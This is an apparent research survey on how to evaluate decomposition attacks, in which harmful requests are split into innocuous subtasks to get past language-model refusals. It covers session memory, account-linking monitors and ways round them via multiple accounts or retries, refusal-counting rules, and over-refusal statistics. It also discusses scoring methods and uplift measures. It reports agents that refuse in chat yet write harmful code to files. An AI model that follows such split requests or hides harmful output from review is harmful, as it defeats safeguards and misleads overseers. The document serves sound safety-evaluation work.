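Steinberg and Gal compared their usual separate sessions with a single session that the agent resumed for each ticket. Remembering the earlier tickets lowered the attack success rate by 22.6 percentage points for GPT 5.3, 15.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT 5.4, and made almost no difference for the Gemini and Kimi agents. They conclude that memory closes about half the gap between split and direct requests, but these drops imply a smaller share. GPT 5.3 produced the security hole in 85.9% of cases with split tickets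 and 20.4% with direct requests, so its drop closes about a third of the gap, and the other drops close even less.

Memory may have mattered little here because the agents in separate sessions could already read the code from earlier tickets. Steinberg and Gal had also kept only tickets that looked like ordinary engineering work, so even an agent that remembered all three had little reason to be suspicious. The drops may not be due to refusals, because the GPT agents mostly wrote a safer version instead of declining when asked directly for the vulnerable code.

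The third comparison is less relevant to decomposition attacks. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides security tasks into three phases, from analyzing a flaw to exploiting it. Each phase normally starts with a fresh context, but the paper also explores carrying the context over from one phase to the next. The phases become openly more dangerous, so the model can recognize the last one as risky without seeing the earlier ones.

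None of these three comparisons varied the number of accounts. A fuller design would take one fixed set of subtasks and run it under four rules:

- one conversation
- a new session for each subtask, with no monitor
- a new session for each subtask, with a monitor that links sessions by account
- the same monitor, with the subtasks spread over several accounts.

The evaluator would keep the wording, order and number of calls the same in every condition. Each subtask would have to make sense on its own, because "now do the same for the second file" works in a conversation but not in a new session. If one subtask needs the result of another, the evaluator should supply that result in the same form in every condition. For agents, the evaluator would also reset the workspace before each run.

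In a hypothetical evaluation, an attack completes 30 of 100 tasks in one conversation and 50 when split across separate sessions. A monitor that links sessions by account reduces this to 35, but the attack completes 48 when the attacker uses five accounts. The monitor is then useful mainly against attackers who can't easily get more accounts.

The design also needs harmless sequences run under the same rules, because a model may refuse more often in long conversations regardless of topic. If it refused 2 of 100 harmless sequences in separate sessions and 18 in one conversation, the 20 attacks prevented by using one conversation would be weak evidence that the model had recognized the harmful goal. DecomposedHarm could supply the sequences, since it pairs its harmful ones with ordinary jobs of the same structure.

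## What counts as a refusal

Suppose the newspaper's chatbot answers 29 of a reader's 30 clues and declines one. An evaluator could apply any of four rules to this result:

- Any subtask: the whole crossword counts as refused, because the chatbot declined a clue.
- Share of subtasks: the refusal rate is 1 in 30, or 3.3%.
- Essential subtask: the refusal counts only if the reader can't do without that answer. If the crossing words supply its letters, it doesn't count.
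- Stopped attack: the refusal counts only if the reader ends up without the completed crossword.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose one chatbot declines a single random clue in every crossword, while another answers every clue in four crosswords out of five and declines every clue in the fifth. Under the any-subtask rule, the first refuses 100% of crosswords and the second only 20%. But readers could finish nearly every crossword with the first chatbot's help, and only about four in five with the second's.

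Kothamasu and colleagues use the any-subtask rule in DecompBench, and Xu Li and colleagues apply it to the turns of MT-AgentRisk. By contrast, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts only agent runs that end in a refusal.

To find out which subtasks are essential, an evaluator could rerun the composer with one answer missing each time and check whether the final result is still right. Removing single answers can miss some cases, because the composer may succeed when either of two answers is missing but fail when both are.

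### From subtasks to tasks

Suppose the target model refuses each subtask with probability *p*, regardless of what it did with the others. The share of tasks with *n* subtasks that contain at least one refusal is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With six subtasks and a 3% chance of refusing each one, this is

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%.

The chance that at least one subtask is refused is 9% with three subtasks and 31% with twelve. Under the any-subtask rule, an evaluator who splits tasks more finely will report that the model is more cautious, unless the smaller subtasks also look more innocent.

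Refusals are unlikely to be independent, since some tasks have more alarming topics than others. If the refused 3% of subtasks were concentrated in as few tasks as possible, only 3% of tasks would contain a refusal, but if no task contained more than one, 18% would. Evaluators should therefore report both the share of subtasks refused and the share of tasks containing a refusal, because neither can be calculated from the other.

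### When a refused task still succeeds

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the subtasks that Brown and colleagues sent it from BSD's biology questions. If it decided on each subtask independently, the share of six-part tasks that got through without a refusal would be

0.483⁶ ≈ 1.3%.

The attack got about half of the questions right against GPT-5, even though the any-subtask rule would count GPT-5 as having resisted almost every attempt. Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, but guessing alone would get only about a quarter right, so the subtasks that GPT-5 did answer must have helped.

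The 1.3% depends heavily on the assumption that refusals are independent across subtasks. The subtasks of one question share a topic, so GPT-5 may have answered all of them for some questions and none for others. At the extreme, 48.3% of tasks would pass without a refusal, and the any-subtask rule would give about the same result as the final answers. We can't tell from the average alone where GPT-5 falls between these two cases.

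For BSD, the share of subtasks answered is a better guide to the attack's accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0% of its subtasks, and the attack with the untrained decomposer got 41.6% of the questions right. Brown and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two measures across target models.

A refused subtask is much more likely to stop the attack in DecompBench than in a multiple-choice test. Kothamasu and colleagues found no task in which the agent refused a subtask and the attack still fully succeeded. For example, GPT-5 refused about 23 of the 253 split tasks and completed about 70% of the others. If its refusals had made no difference, we would expect the attack to succeed on about 16 of those 23 tasks, but it succeeded on none. For full success, the any-subtask and stopped-attack rules therefore give the same result in DecompBench, but they could give very different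 results in BSD.

### Few refusals and many failures in DecompBench

Kothamasu and colleagues count a refusal only when the agent explicitly declines to proceed. A capability failure is any task that the agent neither refused nor fully completed. The table gives both as percentages of all 253 tasks, with the capability failures calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Refusals, monolithic request | Refusals, split task | Capability failures, split task |
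|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 42% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 66% |

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the monolithic requests, and splitting the tasks removed most of these refusals. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few tasks to begin with. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* reported a similar drop in an earlier experiment, where splitting harmful agent tasks lowered GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%.

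Split attacks usually failed because the agent lacked the skill to complete the task, not because it refused. Capability failures made up between 67.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 97.2% (Qwen3-Coder-30B) of the tasks that each agent did not complete. A low success rate may therefore reflect only a lack of skill. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused the fewest tasks of the seven agents, but it would look the safest by success rate alone because its rate was the lowest, at 32%. A more skillful model that refused as rarely could complete most of the tasks.

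The causes of failure partly support this reading. Kothamasu and colleagues sorted the capability failures into eight kinds. Misuse of a service, such as a malformed command, was the most common kind for four of the seven agents, though no kind accounted for more than 30% of any agent's failures. In one case, the agent understood that it had to write records into a database table but kept mistyping column names and values until it ran out of steps. In another, an agent misread a simulated employee's reply, passed the wrong value to every later subtask, and then reported success. Better models would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

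The agents often came close to finishing. Among 198 capability failures by GPT-5-mini, pooled over three runs, the first error came in the first third of the subtasks 28% of the time, in the middle third 15%, and in the last third 57%.

However, the more advanced GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had more capability failures than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, based on their own reading of the runs. Some of these failures may also be quiet refusals, in which the agent avoids the harmful part without openly declining, as the GPT agents did when they wrote safer code in MOSAIC-Bench. DecompBench would record such behavior as a capability failure, because that category includes everything that is neither an explicit refusal nor a full success. Quiet refusals might persist or even become more common in better models.

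One check is to give the same agent harmless tasks that need the same operations in the same services. If it completed 90% of those but only 60% of the harmful tasks it did not refuse, lack of skill would not explain the gap.

Xu Li and colleagues classified the failures in MT-AgentRisk in a similar way. Across six agents, 302 runs (about 14%) were neither completed nor refused. Of these, 74% had technical causes such as execution errors. The rest included runs that stopped early, some of which could also be quiet refusals.

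### Telling refusals from failures

Evaluators also disagree about replies that fall between a refusal and an attempt. The refusal detector in *Helpful to a Fault* covers implicit refusals as well as explicit ones. In the paper's example, it labels a reply as a refusal because the model states its tools can't analyze audio. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, counts a reply as a refusal only when the agent cites ethical, legal or moral grounds. Under that rule, an agent that tried the task and then reported a missing tool would count as having failed the task rather than refused it.

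Automatic detectors can blur this distinction further. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, describes its detector as a heuristic. The detector looks for stock phrases of apology, inability or policy in messages where the agent calls no tool, so it could count "Sorry, I can't find the file" as a refusal.

Vague and partial answers need their own category. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests with text and other media, has five labels: compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-responsive. How an evaluator groups such labels can matter more than the differences between models. Liao and colleagues found 3.2% outright refusals and 7.2% partial refusals. If refusals were independent, 15% of their five-part goals would contain at least one outright refusal, and 42% would contain at least one outright or partial refusal.

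A partial answer may still give the attacker everything they need. If a user asks for the capital of Norway and the chatbot replies that it can't help with crosswords but that Norway's largest city is Oslo, it has refused but also supplied the answer. In tests that collect information, the evaluator can pass partial answers to the composer, regardless of how they were labeled, and check whether they improve the final result.

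Sometimes a provider's filter blocks the request or the model's reply. *Beyond Success Rate* counts these blocks as refusals. The attacker gets no answer either way, but a developer needs to know whether the model or the filter stopped the subtask, and someone who runs an open model without the filter would not have that protection. Suppose a model declines 3% of subtasks and a filter blocks another 5%. If each task has six independent subtasks, 17% of tasks contain a refusal by the model and 39% contain a refusal or a block. An evaluator whose software logs blocks as technical errors would report the 17% and count the remaining blocked tasks as capability failures.

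### Asking again, and refusing too late

DecompBench's attacker never retries a refused request, which is probably part of the reason no attack in that benchmark succeeded after a refusal. STING's attacker can try again, so a refusal uses up only one turn, and a successful attack may include dozens of refusals.

A few retries could make a big difference. If GPT-5 had an independent 48.3% chance of answering a BSD subtask on each attempt, three attempts would get an answer to 86% of subtasks. The share of six-part tasks with every part answered would rise from 1.3% to 41%. Real refusals are more consistent because a model tends to respond the same way to the same wording, so 41% is optimistic for an attacker who only repeats the question. An attacker who rewords it might do better.

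*Beyond Success Rate* stops a run at the first refusal its software detects and scores whatever the agent has produced by then. This measures how often agents refuse, but it can't show whether a persistent user would have got the work done. The paper also counts refusals differently in its two benchmarks. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, a run counts as a refusal only if it failed and either its last message was a refusal or a filter intervened. In BOTS v1, which tests defensive work, a refusal anywhere in the run counts, even if the agent earns points after a retry.

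*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) directly measures whether refusals persist, using a metric for agents that refuse and later comply. It tests agents in conversations that average 14.7 turns, with a simulated user that can adapt to a refusal.

A refusal can also come after the harm. The *TAMAS* judge has a separate label for an agent that takes at least one step towards the task and then refuses, but DecompBench and MT-AgentRisk treat early and late refusals alike. Some DecomposedHarm sequences continue after the harmful goal is achievable. Under the any-subtask rule, refusing just one of those later subtasks would count as a refusal.

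Judging only the last reply causes a similar problem. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) uses MT-AgentRisk but counts an attack as successful if the agent's final response is not a refusal. An agent that does the damage in the second turn but refuses in the last is therefore rated safe, while one that tries the task and fails counts as a successful attack. Xu Li and colleagues would classify the second agent's run as a failure, so the two papers' attack success rates are not comparable even though both use tasks from the same benchmark.

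Checking only an agent's replies may also miss harmful content, since agents can decline in chat and still write it to files. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) got 8 harmful answers out of 816 when they asked directly and 816 out of 816 during routine-looking coding work, according to Help Net Security's *Your coding agent says no in chat and yes in the code*. A grader therefore has to check an agent's files and actions as well as its messages.

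### What the same refusals cost honest users

The chance of a refusal grows with the number of steps for honest users, just as it does for attackers. If a model refuses 3% of harmless steps, about 17% of honest six-step jobs will include at least one refusal.

This makes GPT-5's results on BSD hard to interpret. If the subtasks are truly harmless biology questions, GPT-5 fails to answer about half of such questions, which would be a legitimate complaint for students and researchers. If many of the subtasks are not harmless, the refusals may be justified, but then the decomposer often failed to make the subtasks harmless. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since Brown and colleagues describe the subtasks of split WMDP questions as ones that frontier models answer without refusal. The BSD subtasks must therefore differ from ordinary biology questions in some way that triggers refusals,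 though the trigger may be alarming words rather than dangerous content.

In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif and colleagues measure over-refusal in agents, though not on the subtasks of a decomposition attack. Each scenario has a policy that permits or prohibits an action, so the same refusal can be correct in one run and an over-refusal in another. Runs that end because a tool broke go into a separate category. The table shows what the paper calls preliminary results for 5 of the 13 models.

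| Model | Unsafe completions | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 33% |

A high refusal rate alone is weak evidence that a model refuses the right things, because models with more over-refusals do not always have fewer unsafe completions. Among all 13 models, Mistral Large 3 had the most over-refusals and the most unsafe completions, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest of both. Claude Opus 4.6 does fit a trade-off between the two, since it had more over-refusals than Llama-3.3-70B and fewer unsafe completions.

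*Representation Transitions* pairs each harmful run with a harmless one that uses the same tools, and applies the same refusal test to both. For decomposition attacks, the value of this comparison depends on whether each subtask arrives in a new session. If it does, an attacker and an honest user can send the same words, and the model will refuse both equally often. The model can refuse the attacker more often only if it can see earlier subtasks or their traces in files.

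## Scoring what the combined answers deliver

An attacker can get past every refusal and still end up with nothing useful, because some of the answers may be wrong or the attacker may combine the correct ones incorrectly. An evaluator therefore has to score the final result to find out what an attack achieves. Published tests do this in four main ways.

| Score | What it needs | Where it can go wrong |
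|---|---|---|
| Correct multiple-choice answers | A reliable answer key | Lucky guesses count as successes |
| Leaked information | The attacker model's probability for each possible answer | Confident but useless replies can raise the score |
| Checkpoints | A test environment that the evaluator can inspect afterwards | A half-finished task may be harmless or nearly complete |
| Rubric | A grader who understands the subject | A convincing falsehood can get full marks |

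### Multiple-choice questions and lucky guesses

Someone who knows nothing about a subject will get about a quarter of its four-option questions right. The usual correction for guessing assumes that the attacker knows the answer to a share *K* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. The share of correct answers is then *p* = *K* + (1 − *K*)/4, which gives

*K* = (*p* − 0.25)/0.75.

The best decomposition attack on GPT-5 got 50.6% of BSD's biology questions right. Correcting for guessing lowers the score to about 34%, or 17 of the 50 questions, with another 8 right by luck. Because the correction divides by 0.75, it also increases the margin of error from about 14 percentage points to 19.

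Guessing matters even more in the comparison with direct requests. Brown and colleagues give no credit for a refusal, so GPT-5 scored only 1.3% when asked directly, far below chance. A real attacker whose request was refused could still guess. If GPT-5 refused every question it didn't get right, guessing would have raised the direct score to about 26% and reduced the gap to the attack from 49 points to 25. With guesses excluded from both scores, the gap is about 33 points (34% against 1.3%).

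The same rule also lowers the jailbreaks' scores. The best jailbreak scored 18.7% on GPT-5, which is also below chance. Guessing after every refusal could have raised its score to as much as 39%, which would cut decomposition's lead from 32 points to about 12. An evaluator can avoid this problem by having the weak model guess whenever the target refuses, for every attack tested.

The correction assumes that each answer is either known or guessed at random. A composer that can rule out two of the four options but can't choose between the others will be right half the time, which the formula converts to a score of one third. A composer with a misconception may do worse than chance. However, Qwen2.5-7B scores about 30% on its own, which suggests that 25% is a reasonable guess rate for it.

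Multiple-choice options help the attack in ways that no correction to the score can remove. The decomposer can use them to decide what to ask about, and the composer can use them to work by elimination. Outside a test, an attacker usually has to produce the answer, so a multiple-choice score may overstate how much the target's replies would help.

### Measuring leaked information

Counting correct answers ignores changes in confidence. A reader who suspects that a word is OSLO and then becomes certain has learned something, though his answer is the same. Glukhov and colleagues therefore measure how far the attack moves the attacker model's belief in the correct answer. They use open models as attackers, so they can read off the probability each model gives to every option. Let *p*₀ be its probability for the correct option before the attack, and *p*₁ its probability once it has the notes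 from the attack. The impermissible information leakage is

IIL = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁/*p*₀).

The logarithm alone is a common measure of information gained, but it gives the same score to a rise in belief from 0.1% to 0.9% as to a rise from 10% to 90%. An attacker who is 0.9% sure of an answer still can't use it, so Glukhov and colleagues multiply the logarithm by the final belief.

Suppose a reader is stuck on "Capital on a fjord, four letters" and thinks OSLO, ROME, LIMA and BAKU are equally likely. After asking the chatbot a question about Norway, he is 90% sure of OSLO. The leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25) ≈ 1.15. The table compares this with other changes in belief.

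| Belief in the right answer before | After | Logarithm alone | IIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 25% | 3.3% | −2.01 | −0.07 |

In the last row, the chatbot has misled the reader, who is 90% sure of a wrong word and has spread the other 10% over the remaining three. This barely lowers the score. Glukhov and colleagues intend something like this, because they think a provider has no reason to worry about an attacker who becomes confident in a harmless wrong answer.

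That is reasonable for a single question but can mislead when averaged over many. If a chatbot names one of the four words at random and always leaves the reader 90% sure of it, the reader ends up with the right word a quarter of the time, the same as by guessing. The average leakage is still positive, at 0.25 × 1.15 − 0.75 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24, whereas the logarithm alone would average −1.19. A positive average IIL therefore doesn't show that the attacker learned anything, and evaluators should also report accuracy before and after the attack.

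The score also depends on the attacker's initial beliefs. An attacker whose confidence in the correct word rises from 1% to 90% scores 4.05, while one whose confidence rises from 25% to 90% scores 1.15, though both are now equally able to fill in the word. Glukhov and colleagues found that Mistral-7B was generally the most effective of their three attacker models, but they warn that the models are hard to compare because their initial beliefs differed.

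Their 2024 experiment used WMDP questions that at least one of two guard models had flagged: 126 on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on cybersecurity. The guards also screened the attacker's prompts and the target's replies, so they would have blocked a direct question even where the target would have answered it. The attacker could send six prompts, which the decomposition attack split into two rounds of three subquestions. Decomposition leaked more information on average than an adapted version of the jailbreak PAIR, and the guards flagged it less often.

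Decomposition also remained effective against Llama 3.1 70B after unlearning had cut the model's own WMDP accuracy from 66.0% to 37.5%. Unlearning may have left intact the simpler facts needed to answer the subquestions. But the measures could also overstate the attack's success. Besides leakage, Glukhov and colleagues report how often an attacker who was wrong before the attack was right afterwards. An attacker who dropped its first answer and chose at random among the other three would correct a third of its mistakes without learning anything. This measure also leaves out right answers that the attack turned into wrong ones.

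For open-ended tasks, the definition adds up the leakage over every forbidden answer. If the task is to write malware, these answers include every working program. Nobody can list them all, so in practice the measure is limited to questions with a short list of possible answers.

### Checkpoints for agents

After an attack that uses an agent, an evaluator can inspect the files, databases and messages. DecompBench has about 1,030 checkpoints, or four per task. Fixed rules decide 74.9% of them, for example by looking for a particular row in a database. For another 13.3%, a rule extracts a document or message and GPT-4o judges its content. GPT-4o decides the remaining 11.8% by reading the record of what the agent did. When a rule inspects the files, databases or messages directly, an agent can't pass it just by claiming to have finished.

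Kothamasu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if all of a task's checkpoints pass. They also report a checkpoint pass rate, the share of all checkpoints in the benchmark that pass, which gives partial credit.

| Agent | Attack success, monolithic | Attack success, split | Checkpoints passed, monolithic | Checkpoints passed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 68.3% | 12.4% | 87.4% |
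| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 68.1% | 11.0% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 64.4% | 9.8% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.8% | 53.0% | 14.6% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 48.2% | 6.8% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 42.7% | 13.7% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% | 39.2% | 64.5% |

Splitting requests raised attack success from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3% for the six agents that refuse most monolithic requests. This is the benchmark's main result, and it doesn't depend on partial credit.

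The pass rates for monolithic requests are harder to explain. Claude Opus 5 refused all but nine of the 253 tasks. At four checkpoints per task, those nine account for fewer than 40 checkpoints, but the model passed about 140. Most of the passes must come from tasks it refused, unless the nine have far more checkpoints than the rest. The agent may have done some of the work before refusing. Some checkpoints may also be met before the agent starts, or GPT-4o may pass checkpoints it should fail. Running the checks on a freshly reset workplace with no agent would show how many checkpoints pass by default.

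The success rates also depend on how reliably GPT-4o judges checkpoints. One author labeled 150 of the judged checkpoints and agreed with GPT-4o on 91.3%. At that rate, they would disagree on about 22 of the 259 judged checkpoints. One wrong judgment can change the result of a whole task, so if all 22 were in different tasks and each changed the result, the success rate would move by up to 9 points. That is small compared with the effect of splitting, but as large as some of the gaps between agents. GPT-4o also wrote and split the tasks, so its judgments might be lenient towards results that match its own version of the solution.

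### When nine steps out of ten are worth nothing

An attack that completes nine of its ten steps scores 90% under partial credit and zero under a rule that requires full success. Either score can be badly misleading. If the tenth step of a fraud is the bank transfer, the attacker has gained nothing, and 90% overstates the harm. A score of zero understates it when the first nine steps copy a company's customer records and the tenth deletes the traces, because the attacker already has the records.

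Requiring full success can miss harm, as one DecompBench failure shows. The task was to add false records that would blend in with the real ones. The agent added them but reused existing ID numbers, so anyone checking the table would notice. The attack counts as a failure because the records were unconvincing, yet the company's database now contains false entries. Kothamasu and colleagues have another category for runs in which the agent does the harmful action correctly but the wording or metadata gives away its purpose. That giveaway would matter less to an attacker who doesn't mind being discovered.

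The choice of score also changes how agents compare. Qwen3-Coder-30B passes slightly more checkpoints on split tasks than Claude Opus 5, but it leaves more tasks partly done and completes only 32.0% of them, compared with 42.7% for Claude Opus 5. The two look about equally useful to an attacker when scored by partial credit, but Claude Opus 5 is clearly more useful when scored by full success.

Weighting the checkpoints would help only if someone could justify the weights. It is simpler to decide before the test which checkpoints amount to the harm itself, much as DecomposedHarm marks the subtask at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. The evaluator could then report three numbers: how often the attack did the harm, how often it also finished everything else, and how often it did only preparatory work.

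### Rubrics graded by a model

If the result of an attack is a set of instructions or an essay, there may be no answer key and no database to inspect. Evaluators then usually have a model grade the text against a written rubric. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a rubric that Brown and colleagues later used to show how well small open models do on HarmBench. The grading model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

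(1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*)/2,

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply that gets 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5.

The rubric was a response to tests that counted any reply without a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues had tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. To compare scoring methods, they paid five people to rate 1,361 replies and took the median rating as the truth. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the replies' usefulness by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ranking of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the ranking from human ratings. The rubric's average bias was 0.01, and its rank correlation was 0.85.

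The rubric's average error was 0.08 over all replies, but 0.20 on those that people had rated above zero. The published averages imply that people rated about three quarters of the replies zero, and the overall error was low largely because the rubric scored these accurately. Decomposition attacks tend to produce partly correct answers, so 0.20 is the better guide to how accurately a rubric would score them.

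A convincing answer may also be wrong. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, which made the replies easy to check. BSD requires questions too hard for a weak model, so a grader may not know the right answer and can easily give full marks to a confident mistake. The good results of 2024 are therefore weak evidence that rubric scores are reliable on tasks for which an attacker would need a strong model's help.

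The grader also needs the composer's final answer, because the target's reply to a subtask is likely to score low against the harmful question even if it supplies an essential piece. If a test turns the score into a yes or no, the cutoff matters too. Isak and Dressman, for instance, counted a run as successful if it earned half the points on a checklist, which is a low cutoff for a task that fails unless every part is right.

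### Whose knowledge is in the final answer

The final answer depends on the composer as well as the target. In a crossword with thirty words, for example, the score will be low if the composer puts several words in the wrong squares, even if the chatbot supplied every word. An expert composer may complete the grid with hardly any help, so a high score is little evidence of how much the chatbot contributed.

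Evaluators can first run the composer without the target's replies to see what it can do alone. In a hypothetical test, a weak composer gets 30% of tasks right without the replies and 50% with them, while a strong composer gets 75% and 85%. An evaluator who reported only the strong composer's 85% would attribute to the target many successes that the composer could achieve alone. The weak composer's 20-point gain is a better estimate of what that attacker got from the target, but a more capable attacker might have made better use of the same replies.

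Removing the replies also removes whatever the composer gained from working through the subquestions. The control in which the weak model answers its own subtasks avoids this problem, and leakage scores need it too. IIL measures change from the attacker's initial belief, so what the attacker already knew adds little to the score, but any improvement from extra reasoning counts as information leaked by the target.

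The evaluator can also change some of the replies as a check. If the evaluator replaces OSLO with BERN and the composer still writes OSLO, the answer must have come from the composer's own training or the crossing words. If the composer copies BERN, it is relying on the target. Repeating this across many tasks would show how often correct final answers come from the replies. It would also show how often false replies lead to wrong final answers, which matters to providers considering giving suspicious users wrong answers.

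DecompBench has no separate composer, but an agent can fill in missing details from its own knowledge, and the checkpoints record only the outcome.

### The jailbreak tax

An attack can also make the target's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak gets it to answer. They define this loss as

*tax* = (*base* − *attacked*)/*base*,

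where *base* is the accuracy of the model without the safeguard and *attacked* is its accuracy on the questions it answers under attack. If a model gets 80% right normally and 60% of its jailbroken answers are right, the tax is 25%. Refusals don't count, so the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the attack gets one.

Usually only a model's developer has the version without safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse school mathematics or biology questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safeguards and reworded arithmetic problems to be about things like bombs. The model refused these problems 92.8% of the time. As a control, they also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, to check whether the odd wording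 alone made them harder.

The tax varied widely among the eight attacks tested. On school mathematics, PAIR reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy by about nine tenths, while an attack that showed the model many examples of forbidden answers reduced it very little. Attacks that got answers equally often could have very different taxes. On the reworded problems, PAIR and a related method got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% under some attacks. The tax was not lower for larger models or higher for harder problems.

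Souly and colleagues found the same pattern a year earlier. The jailbreaks best at getting safeguarded models to reply also tended to lower the quality of replies from a model without safeguards and GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions.

Taxes on multiple-choice questions are not directly comparable with taxes on questions without options. The Llama model got 79.2% of the WMDP biology questions right before it learned to refuse them. If a jailbreak reduced it to blind guessing, it would still get 25% right, for a tax of only 68%. On mathematics problems with no options, the tax for a model that has lost all its ability is close to 100%. Correcting the accuracies before and after the jailbreak for guessing would put both types of question on the same scale.

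None of the eight attacks was a decomposition attack, but the lower accuracy on split WMDP questions suggests that decomposition attacks also make answers less accurate. The cause is different, because the target can still answer each subtask as well as usual.

Nikolić and colleagues' definition of the tax doesn't apply directly, because a composer can produce a final answer even if the target refused half the subtasks. Every task then counts as answered, and the tax includes the effects of refusals. An evaluator could separate them, using only harmless material, by calculating the tax on tasks where the target answered every subtask. Suppose a chatbot solves 90% of clues without restrictions, and the composer's finished grids are 72% correct when the chatbot has answered every clue. The tax is then 20%, and it can't be due to refusals.

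### Checking a score against experts

Validation against human raters is useful only if the raters can recognize a right answer. Souly and colleagues' raters could look up what they didn't know, but hard biology would need specialist raters. Evaluators won't test harmful instructions by carrying them out, and Nikolić and colleagues point out that even people find it difficult to judge whether such instructions would work.

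A sensible first step is to test the grading model on a harmless task of similar difficulty whose correct result is known. If the model can't tell good answers from plausible wrong ones there, its scores on hazardous tasks deserve little trust. Experts can then grade a sample of the hazardous results under suitable security. They shouldn't know which attack produced each answer or what score the grading model gave it. The sample should include strong answers from a helpful-only model and answers with deliberate errors, because experts, like grading models, can be misled by confident writing.

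At least two experts should grade each answer independently. If the experts agree on only 85% of answers, a grading model that agrees with one of them on 85% is doing about as well as could be expected. The 91.3% agreement in DecompBench is hard to interpret without this comparison, and it has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

Overall agreement also hides the direction of the errors. Let *s* be the share of answers good enough for the experts that the grading model passes, and *f* the share of bad answers that it passes. If the model passes a share *O* of all answers, the true success rate is

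*T* = (*O* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

The correction for guessing is the special case in which *s* is 1 and *f* is 0.25. Suppose the grading model passes 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. An observed success rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of 47%, which is close enough for most purposes, but an observed rate of 12% corresponds to a true rate of 2.4%. False passes can therefore account for most of the apparent successes against a well-defended target, where true successes are rare.

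The two error rates may vary by attack. A failed jailbreak often produces a refusal or nonsense, which is easy to reject. A failed decomposition attack is more likely to produce a fluent answer with one wrong step, and a grading model will probably pass more of those. Evaluators who compare the two kinds of attack should have experts grade samples from each and estimate *s* and *f* separately for each attack.

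## Measuring uplift over what the attacker could do alone

A misuse rate counts every harmful task the attacker completes, including those he could have completed without the target model. Misuse uplift subtracts the second group. Brown and colleagues define it as

*uplift* = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak),

where *r*(attack) is the misuse rate with the target's help and *r*(weak) is the rate the weak model reaches when asked to do the same tasks directly.

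Suppose a reader solves 12 of 30 crossword clues alone and 27 with a chatbot's help. His rate rises from 40% to 90%, so the net uplift is 50 percentage points, or 15 clues. The chatbot may have helped him with 17 clues and talked him out of the right answer to two others.

Another measure divides the net gain of 15 clues by the 18 that the reader had missed, which gives 83%. The two measures can rank readers differently. A better solver who goes from 24 clues to all 30 gains only 20 percentage points but scores 100% on the second measure. Evaluators should therefore publish the success rates with and without help, so that others can calculate whichever measure they need.

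### Separating the target's help from the splitting

In 2024, before Brown and colleagues defined misuse uplift, Jones and colleagues compared pairs of models with each model alone. One experiment used 300 programming tasks, each requiring a deliberate security flaw. A Claude 3 model did the harmless part of each task and a weak model did the rest. GPT-4 then judged whether the program worked and contained the flaw.

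In the first of two baselines, a model got the whole task in one prompt. In the second, the same model did all the parts of the split task, which shows how much splitting helps without a better model.

| Weak model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, split task | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

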